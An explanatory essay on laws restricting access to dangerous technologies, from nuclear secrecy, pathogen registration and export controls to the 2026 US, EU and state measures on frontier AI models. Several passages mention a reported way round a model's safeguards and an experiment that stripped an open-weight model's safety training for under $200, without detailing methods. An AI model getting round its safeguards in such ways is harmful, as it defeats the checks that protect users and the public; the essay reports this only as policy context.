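# Laws restricting access to dangerous capabilities, and the case for keeping them

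## What access-restricting laws do

An access restriction is a legal rule that limits who may obtain or use a technology, whatever they intend to do with it. Governments have applied such rules to nuclear weapon designs, dangerous pathogens, strong encryption and advanced computer chips, and since June 2026 the United States has applied them to certain artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and harmful or military uses. Restrictions therefore fall mainly on people with legitimate reasons to want access, and much of the debate over these laws is about whether that burden is justified.

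Two other kinds of law deal with the same dangers at a later stage. Laws against misuse punish what a person does or intends to do, and liability law lets an injured party recover money after the harm. American law on pathogens includes all three kinds. Under the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, a person who keeps anthrax bacteria for use as a weapon faces up to life in prison, and the prosecutor must prove that purpose. A family whose relative dies after a laboratory leak can sue the laboratory for negligence. Under the access rules, a microbiologist who knowingly keeps the same bacteria for vaccine work in an unregistered freezer commits a crime, even if she has hurt nobody and never meant to.

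### What a restriction can attach to

Some laws restrict access to materials or machines. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, for example, governs who may hold listed pathogens and toxins. Other laws restrict access to knowledge or software, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 does with information about nuclear weapons.

A law can also restrict services. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the US government control what Americans do as well as what they ship, so an American engineer may need permission to help with a foreign missile programme even if the missile contains no American parts. Finally, a law can exclude categories of people. Section 175b of the federal criminal code bars certain people from possessing listed pathogens, including fugitives, people convicted of serious crimes, unlawful drug users and most nationals of countries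 that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism.

Real regimes combine different kinds of restriction. The pathogen rules control a material largely by vetting people, and an export licence for a machine usually covers the manuals and know-how too. The mix affects how well a restriction holds, because an inspector can count freezers or centrifuges but can't take knowledge back from people who have learned it.

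### Restricted Data

The American system of nuclear secrecy began without any law. In 1939 and 1940, physicists in the United States, notably Leo Szilard, pressed their colleagues to withhold papers on uranium fission for fear that Nazi Germany would use them. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of US secrecy rules, one withheld paper reported that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had in sufficient quantity. Quist reasonably speculates that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

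Congress turned the practice into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The first draft was meant to leave basic science free and control only related technical information. Nobody could find a workable line between the two, and the final Act controlled nearly everything. The 1954 Act, which replaced it and still applies, defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified.

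The law defines the category rather than listing what belongs to it. Information that fits the definition belongs to the category from the moment it exists, without any official having to act, and specialists call such information "born classified". Ordinary state secrets, by contrast, become secret only when an official decides that they should be.

Even a private person who works something out with her own money, under no government contract, may have produced Restricted Data. The Act allows her to produce it but not to pass it to anyone who lacks authority to receive it, and Quist points out that she might not be allowed to keep it herself. The government has seldom had to compel private parties to comply. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb, and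 the magazine did so and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, at the Commission's request. Quist counts only one lawsuit against a private party that refused, over an article in *The Progressive* in 1979.

The Department of Energy, which inherited the Commission's powers over this information, has a procedure for applying the statute, set out in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, text of 9 July 2026). New information inside the definition counts as secret until the department's Director of the Office of Classification makes an initial determination. The Director presumes that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in making nuclear material are secret, and that basic science, generic weapons effects and most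 information on civilian power reactors are open.

The Director then weighs seven criteria, including whether publication would help a foreign state or terrorist group build a weapon, whether the public would benefit from it, and whether knowledgeable observers already know the information so well that classifying it would make the system look foolish. If significant doubt remains, the Director cannot classify the information. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information. They must do so in writing, and the department must then announce the decision in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette. A Secretary first used this power in June 2001, on SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium.

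Quist doubted that an earlier version of these rules was consistent with the Act. On his reading, the Act itself classifies information and officials can only release it, so a rule against classifying in cases of doubt gives them discretion that Congress may never have granted.

People need a security clearance and a work-related reason to see Restricted Data. Since 1955 companies have also been able to apply for permits to use data with civil applications. Unauthorised publication does not declassify anything, although a sufficiently credible disclosure will prompt the Department of Energy to consider declassification. People with access must not confirm or comment on what they see in print.

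The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* section sets a maximum penalty of life in prison for anyone who discloses the data intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. The maximum is ten years for someone who only has reason to believe the data will be used for either purpose. Like a law against misuse, these penalties depend on the person's state of mind. The rest of the scheme restricts access through clearances, permits, and the government's power to ask a court for an injunction before publication.

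### Select agents

The eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (August 2026 text) lists 36 agents and toxins that could severely threaten public health, including ricin, Ebola virus and smallpox virus. It lists another eight, including anthrax bacteria, that threaten animals as well as people. A laboratory needs the same registration to hold nucleic acids that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus as it does to hold the virus itself.

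The regulation also does not cover microbes that nobody has collected from their natural environment, dead samples, or small quantities of toxin. A researcher can hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering, though anyone who transfers such an amount must record who received it and for what legitimate purpose. A hospital laboratory that finds anthrax in a patient's sample also does not need to register if it secures the sample, reports the finding, and transfers or destroys the bacteria within seven days.

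Everyone else applies for a certificate from the Department of Health and Human Services, through the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The laboratory names a Responsible Official, who must be physically present at the site. The Attorney General then carries out a security risk assessment of that official, the institution and whoever owns or controls it. Government bodies, including accredited public universities, are exempt from the assessment of the institution and its owner. Each person with access then needs individual approval after a separate assessment. "Access" includes the ability to gain possession, so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval even if she never opens it. The certificate covers one location, specific agents and specific activities. Certificates and individual approvals last at most three years.

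The health department decides who may have access, jointly with the Department of Agriculture for agents that also threaten animals. It must refuse anyone in a category barred by section 175b. It may also refuse anyone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of acting for a foreign power, even though such suspicion would not be enough for a criminal conviction. A laboratory that is denied registration can appeal, but the denial stands in the meantime. Under section 175b, knowing possession without a required registration carries up to five years in prison, and possession by a barred person carries up to ten.

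A good purpose does not excuse anyone from applying under this procedure, so the select-agent rules are about as pure an access restriction as American law has.

### An export licence

An export control requires people to get government permission before they send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad or transfer them to foreign persons. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) authorizes these controls, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department enforces, set out the details.

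An American firm that wants to sell a precision machine tool to a foreign buyer must first classify the tool. It compares the technical specifications with the Commerce Control List, which gives every listed item a code and one or more reasons for control, such as national security or nuclear non-proliferation. It then looks up those reasons on a chart of countries. The same tool may need a licence for China but not for Canada. If the chart shows that a licence is required, the firm checks whether a standing exception covers the sale.

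Most American goods are not on the list by name and usually ship without a licence, but the exporter still has to consider who is buying and why. Commerce publishes an Entity List of organisations that cannot receive specified items without a licence. Almost any item also needs a licence if it is intended for certain uses, such as chemical weapons or missiles. Commerce can also tell a single company, in an "is-informed letter", that it needs a licence for specified exports, without publishing a rule. The controls on advanced AI chips are part of this same system.

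The American exporter normally applies for the licence. The Commerce Department decides after the Departments of Defense, State and Energy have had a chance to review the application. Disputes among the departments go to committees of more senior officials and, if still unresolved, to the President. Officials may attach conditions to the licence, such as who may operate the machine or whether the buyer may resell it.

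The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section of ECRA allows a fine of up to $1 million for a wilful violation and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Commerce can also impose penalties without a criminal case, after an agency hearing. It can fine the violator $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, revoke its licences, or bar it from exporting controlled items. A company that depends on foreign sales may well fear the export ban most. Anyone who finances, stores or services an item while knowing that it was exported illegally also commits a violation.

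### Deemed exports and published information

ECRA counts the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, because knowledge can reach a foreign country without any goods crossing a border. This is usually called a deemed export, and the EAR generally treat it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A conversation can count as a release, and so can letting a visitor inspect equipment closely enough to learn how it works. A chip company in Texas that hires a Chinese engineer on a work visa may need a licence before she sits in on a design meeting. If she becomes a US permanent resident, she is no longer a foreign person under the rule, and the company can share the same design with her without a licence.

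The EAR do not, however, apply to most technology and software that is already published, meaning available to the public without restrictions on its further circulation, whether in a book, at an open conference or on a website. Encryption software has been the main exception. The EAR also exclude the results of fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish and share.

Restricted Data stays restricted after it appears in print, but under the EAR, an owner can take unclassified technology out of the control system by posting it on an open website. This exclusion keeps export officials from regulating libraries and lectures. It also means that a company may need a licence to give a design to one foreign customer but not to publish it for everyone, which is awkward if the concern is who gets the design. The same problem arises with AI models that their developers publish for anyone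 to download.

### Making controls work across countries

A national control binds only those the nation can enforce it against. If the United States blocks the sale of a machine tool but a Japanese or German firm sells an equivalent, the American firm loses the sale and the buyer still gets the tool.

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which they set up in 1949 and ran from Paris without a treaty. Members kept common lists of arms, nuclear items and dual-use goods that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, and later to China. A government that wanted to make an exception needed the consent of all the others. Each member enforced the controls itself, and enforcement could fail badly. In the 1980s investigators found that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had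 supplied the Soviet Union with machine tools and control systems capable of shaping submarine propellers.

CoCom's members had united against the Soviet bloc, and they dissolved CoCom in March 1994, soon after the bloc collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Its members agree by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use items, and much of the Commerce Control List follows the dual-use list. Each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. Members notify one another of certain refusals, but none can block another's export. Membership is also much wider than CoCom's. Russia has belonged from the start, and India became the 42nd member in 2017.

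Under CoCom, one ally could veto another's shipment to Moscow. Wassenaar replaced that veto over individual sales with one over the control lists, so Russia can stop the other members from adding an item. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and several partners have responded by adopting some new controls in parallel, outside the arrangement. These controls work only to the extent that the partners with the relevant industries choose to adopt them.

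### How a restriction ends

Congress can repeal a restriction, as it did in 1964 when it ended the government's monopoly on owning plutonium and enriched uranium, though private owners still needed a licence. A restriction can also end without a vote if the law has a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The federal programme for securing high-risk chemical plants lapsed this way in 2023. However, restrictions can remain in force after a law lapses. ECRA's predecessor, the Export Administration Act of 1979, expired in 2001, but successive presidents kept the same export regulations in force until 2018 by declaring a national emergency under a different statute.

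A law can also stay in force but cover less. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act let officials release data only if publication would not adversely affect the common defence. The 1954 Act, as it still appears in the U.S. Code, lets them release data that can be published "without undue risk", which accepts that there may be some risk. Companies wanted the information to build power reactors, and Congress wanted them to have it. Raising a numerical threshold can also narrow a rule. In the 1990s the United States required licences for exports of computers above a certain speed, and it repeatedly raised that speed as ordinary machines caught up.

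Foreign availability is a more formal route. An exporter can argue that a control achieves nothing because buyers in the target country can already get enough of a comparable item, of similar quality, from a non-American source. If Commerce agrees, it has a legal ground for lifting the control, but the President can keep it in place for national security reasons.

A law can also end through non-enforcement, when officials open no cases or approve every application. This ending is the hardest for outsiders to detect. It is also the easiest to reverse, because a new administration can start enforcing the unchanged law immediately, and a company that relied on the lack of enforcement may be held liable for past sales.

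Who can end a restriction depends on where the rule is written. A statute stands until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An agency writes regulations under a statute and can rewrite them, usually after giving the public notice and a chance to comment. A president directs the agencies by executive order, and a successor can revoke the order on taking office. The definition of Restricted Data and the life sentence for betraying it are in a statute. The select-agent list, the 1-milligram limit for botulinum toxin and the Commerce Control List are in regulations. The system for ordinary classified information rests largely on an executive order.

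In April 2025 President Trump, acting without Congress, ordered several agencies to put expiry dates into their energy regulations, including those issued under the Atomic Energy Act. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule of 29 May, would have carried out the order. Most of the regulations it covered would have expired after one year unless the department extended them. Those on access to classified information, including the Restricted Data procedure, would have had five years. The department argued that just promising to review old rules gives an agency too little incentive to do it.

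The Department of Energy had expected no controversy over its rule on zero-based regulating and used a fast-track procedure that one significant objection could stop. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the department received objections, including a commenter's complaint that the regulations could expire automatically even if it never held the public consultations it had promised. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July, four days before it was to take effect. An identical proposal, published on the same day as the rule, was still pending, with no date for a decision.

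If the Department of Energy's classification regulations had expired, the Atomic Energy Act would still have made nuclear data secret from birth, as it did for half a century before the department first codified its procedure in 1998. Expiry would have removed the limits on officials: the seven criteria, the rule against classifying in cases of doubt, and the requirement that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary personally decide on private research. Export controls depend more heavily on regulations. ECRA gives the power to control exports, but the EAR specify what is controlled, so little would need a licence without them. Commerce can also change its rules faster than the Department of Energy can, because Congress exempted most export regulation from the ordinary requirement of notice and comment.

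## How governments now restrict access to AI models

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, but until June 2026 AI companies mostly decided for themselves who could use their models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended export controls to the weights of some models, the numbers learned in training that allow anyone who has them to run the model. But the Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing that rule, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes on Mondaq.

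### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Companies usually sell frontier models, those among the most capable yet built, to anyone who will pay. They rely on safeguards, meaning training and filters that make the model refuse dangerous requests. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for Mythos Preview and let only a handful of organisations use it.

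Anthropic chose which organisations could use the model, under a defensive cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing, though no law required it to restrict access. This affected researchers who wanted the model but weren't on the list much as a legal restriction would have, except that they had no official to apply to. Federal policy soon adopted the idea of "trusted partners", organisations approved to use a model before, or instead of, the public.

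### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Much of it concerns the defence of government computer systems, but section 3 deals with the release of new models and gives a group of agencies 60 days to do two things.

The agencies had to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and set how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. A company could use it to ask whether a model it was building was covered, give the government access to the model, and work with officials to choose which trusted partners would get early access.

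The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", according to the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Press reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but public release would come after the partner stage, and the order sets no limit on how long that stage may last. A company that followed the whole sequence could therefore wait well over 30 days to sell its model. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR called the cut a minor win for the technology industry.

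Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers departments already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's export control powers under ECRA. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government for breaking the disclaimer.

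### The letter of 12 June

A week after the order, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The events that follow concern these two models, not Mythos Preview, the April model.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report, reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring two of its AI models to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.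 Anthropic said it understood the government's concern to be a reported way round Fable 5's safeguards.

Unlike an ordinary export control, Lutnick's letter did not distinguish between countries or buyers, so a British hospital needed the same licence as a Chinese intelligence agency. Mayer Brown considers it new for Commerce to treat an AI model itself as a controlled item, and to treat remote use of a model as an export. The legality of both is disputed, and at least one customer has sued. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June from Rep. Liccardo's office, described the action as a significant new use of export control powers that raised questions for the whole American AI industry.

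### Why Americans lost access too

The letter left Americans free to use both models. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

An online AI provider may know a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these proves citizenship. A French student in Ohio connects from an American address, and an American on holiday in Rome connects from an Italian one. Even a foreign passport would not show whether the restriction applies, because permanent residents are exempt.

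Business customers make screening even harder. A bank may give thousands of employees access through one account, and a software firm may build the model into a product it sells to strangers. Anthropic would have had to either trust each business to screen its own users or cut it off.

A machine tool exporter can delay a shipment while its lawyers check the buyer, but Anthropic was answering requests continuously, and under Commerce's interpretation any of them might have been an unlicensed export. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have built a system to check identity documents, as banks do, though this would have reduced its users' privacy. Because it had no notice, a complete shutdown was the only safe way to comply.

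Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the letter's restriction also covered the company's own foreign employees. A firm that hires engineers from all over the world could therefore lose some of the staff who might have fixed the reported problem.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes intense daily talks. On 26 June, two weeks after his first letter, Lutnick sent a second letter. As quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic still needed a licence to give the model to anyone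 else, and the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

The model with fewer safeguards therefore returned first. This order makes administrative sense, though it looks backwards if the aim was to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands. Mythos 5 had few users, all organisations that Anthropic had already selected, so officials could go through a list of names. They could not do that for Fable 5, because anyone could sign up to use it. The annex worked rather like the register of laboratories allowed to hold dangerous pathogens, except that no regulation set out how an organisation could get onto it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

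On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 became available again worldwide. It had been offline for nearly three weeks after three days on sale. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to the approved American organisations, but it was still negotiating with the government over restoring access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, even though the licence requirement had ended.

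Lutnick said that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to certain terms, according to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters. One was to look for security risks proactively and address them. Anthropic published its own list of four commitments:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
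- It will investigate significant new ways round its safeguards quickly, tell the government about them, and share the fixes for independent testing.
- It will dedicate staff and a significant amount of computing power to joint security research with the government.
- It will work with the government and its competitors towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic described these as partly a continuation of work it already did with the government. It also added a filter against the reported technique. It acknowledged that the filter would block more harmless requests during routine coding, so the settlement slightly inconvenienced ordinary programmers.

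No statute makes the four commitments binding. The pressure to keep them comes from the chance that Commerce will send another letter, which Anthropic had learned it can do in an afternoon.

Anthropic continued to offer separate public and restricted models after the dispute. When it upgraded both in September, it put Fable 5.1 on general sale but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

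### The GPT-5.6 preview

While Anthropic was negotiating, its main competitor, OpenAI, was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. With Fable 5, officials had acted after the model was already on sale.

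OpenAI agreed. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it opened a limited preview of three versions of the model, called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it shared the participants' names with the government. The newsletter *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* says there were around 20 participants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited launch as "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone.

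OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary and temporary. It argued that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the businesses, developers and cyber defenders who need them. It said it had accepted the limits because they were the best way to get a broad release within weeks. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

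The public was shut out of both GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5, but the companies' legal positions were very different. Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it gave an unauthorized person access to Mythos 5. OpenAI had received only a request, with no publicly known penalty for refusing, and could in theory have launched GPT-5.6 anyway.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said the framework was finished but declined to disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

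Some secrecy is easy to justify. If the government published its cyber tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities worry the NSA. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process. A government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long a decision takes and what happens if the company disagrees. The Department of Energy already publishes its criteria for nuclear secrets.

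The secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies had read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Those developers have particular reason to want to see the framework, because many of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall once published. A small team that can't tell whether the framework covers its model has to guess before making a release it can't undo.

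A coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework's publication. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and sued the agencies (Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government released 132 pages in September. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

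By mid-October the framework was still unpublished. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, or whether a developer that took part could still share a model with foreign governments. The second question matters in practice because the British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched.

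The White House also has an accord with six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it concerns oversight within the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The announced commitments do not include asking permission before releasing a model.

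### Why critics call it licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's steps together create a licensing regime, though he concedes that none does so by itself. He says officials set the standard a model must meet, decide who gets it early and decide when the public may have it. He sees the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

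A voluntary scheme could become compulsory in practice, even without a threat. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, describes two incentives that could have this effect. The threshold is classified, so a company has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. Taking part also becomes a commercial advantage, because officials help to choose the trusted partners. The newsletter also describes the opposite outcome, in which nothing forces companies to take part and the framework becomes irrelevant.

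"Licensing" is the correct word in Anthropic's case, because Commerce told the company it needed a licence and the company stopped serving its customers. The claim is harder to establish for OpenAI, which had a plausible commercial reason to cooperate and says it did so voluntarily. But when OpenAI agreed to the request, it had just seen the government take a competitor's best model off the market with one letter. A request from a government that can do this is hard to refuse, even if nobody mentions the letter. I think Conner's description of what happened in June is broadly right, although two cases are limited evidence of a lasting system.

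Critics also object to the new arrangements' lack of public criteria and a right of appeal, both of which the pathogen regulations provide. There was no published rule on what OpenAI had to do to satisfy the White House, or on how a hospital could join the annex to Lutnick's letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials act arbitrarily and after the fact. Conner gives the hypothetical example of the administration secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. He offers no evidence that anything of the kind has happened, but argues that the public might never find out if it did under the present arrangement.

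### The European Union's power

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, explicitly allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to take general-purpose AI models off the market. These models can perform many kinds of task. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on them since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 93 the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

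The Act sets out how the Commission can reach that point. Developers of the most capable models must test them, manage what the Act calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. If the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. It may then open a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. In June, Anthropic's negotiations with Commerce also ended in commitments, but no published procedure governed those talks.

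A provider does not need the Commission's approval to launch a model, so the Act's power to restrict access applies after release, as Lutnick's first letter did. The Commission also has considerable discretion. Article 93 requires "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but it requires only that a withdrawal be necessary and appropriate.

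Unlike Lutnick's letter, which applied to a class of people, the Commission's power applies to a market. If the Commission ordered a model's withdrawal, the provider would stop offering it to everyone in the EU, regardless of nationality. Companies can already restrict access by region, at least roughly, using location and billing address, and they often launch products in Europe later than elsewhere. A withdrawal in Europe would therefore not require a shutdown in the United States. It would be less effective against an open-weight model, because the Commission could stop a company from distributing new copies but could not retrieve those already downloaded.

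### State laws

American states have passed their own laws on frontier models, and these mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

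None of this allows California to stop a release. But the law can restrict access indirectly, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If a company writes that it will not release a model above a certain level of risk and then releases one, the state can penalise it for breaking its own rule. The company remains free to write a looser rule. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

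New York came closer to a restriction. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that broke this rule could have faced penalties before its model hurt anyone, though it would not have needed official approval before release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 rewrote it largely along the lines of California's law. The prohibition appears to be gone, and the Act now mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, most of them within 72 hours. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

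Illinois's SB 315 probably belongs in the same group, though the evidence is indirect. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that Congress adopt the substance of the Californian, New York and Illinois measures as federal law and then override the states' own rules. OpenAI would be unlikely to propose this if any of the three let officials block its models. A law that requires outside audits restricts access only if a failed audit prevents a release, because otherwise the company can still sell a model that the auditor has reported as dangerous.

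## The case for keeping the restrictions

In early December 2026 Congress was closer to tightening the controls on AI chips than to relaxing them. Congressional leaders had approved adding three bills to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed people who spoke to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bills would limit sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China, limit sales of the machines that make such chips, and require a way to tell which country an exported chip has reached. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backs all three, and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, has campaigned since 2025 for tighter limits on the same trade.

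Warren and Banks argue about one product and one country, but philosophers, lawyers and researchers on AI risk make a more general case. They argue that nobody can take access back once people have it, that a few malicious or careless people can do enormous harm, and that watching a few suppliers takes fewer resources than watching everybody. They add that delay gives defenders time to prepare and that legislatures are slow to restore a law they have repealed. They don't all want the same rules, and some would object to much of what the US government did in June.

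### Access that nobody can take back

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours of Lutnick's letter because its customers used the model remotely and never held the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a company can do while it runs a model on its own servers: watch for abuse, cut off a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes its weights cannot do any of these things with copies that people have downloaded.

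Safeguards are also easy to remove once a model's weights are public. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. A developer's safety tests are therefore a poor guide to the altered versions that other people will make and share.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) extends the argument to unpublished models. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. He asks whether governments that decide in future to restrain AI will still be able to. Deleting a dangerous model would not be enough, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips, and no known method lets one government prove to another that it has deleted them all. The weights of the largest open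 models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Barnett sorts 15 developments by how easily a government could reverse them. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model and its release. He rates only four as reversible, among them the political influence of AI companies. The ratings are his own judgement, but his rating for the release of a model is hard to dispute.

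Irreversibility supports a restriction only if what is released is dangerous enough, and Toh and Jain accept this. They note that open weights let people run models privately on their own computers, audit them independently and adapt them to neglected languages, and they would leave weaker models open to everyone. Withholding a technology can also do permanent harm. If a restriction delays a new medicine by two years, lifting it later cannot help the patients who died in the meantime.

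### A few bad actors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and it could not be un-invented.

Bostrom's main example is a counterfactual history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail because students would work out the method themselves, and banning the materials would fail because they are everywhere. Bostrom expects that many cities would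 be destroyed in such a world, because any large population contains a few people who would use the bomb out of hatred, revenge, greed or delusion. He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

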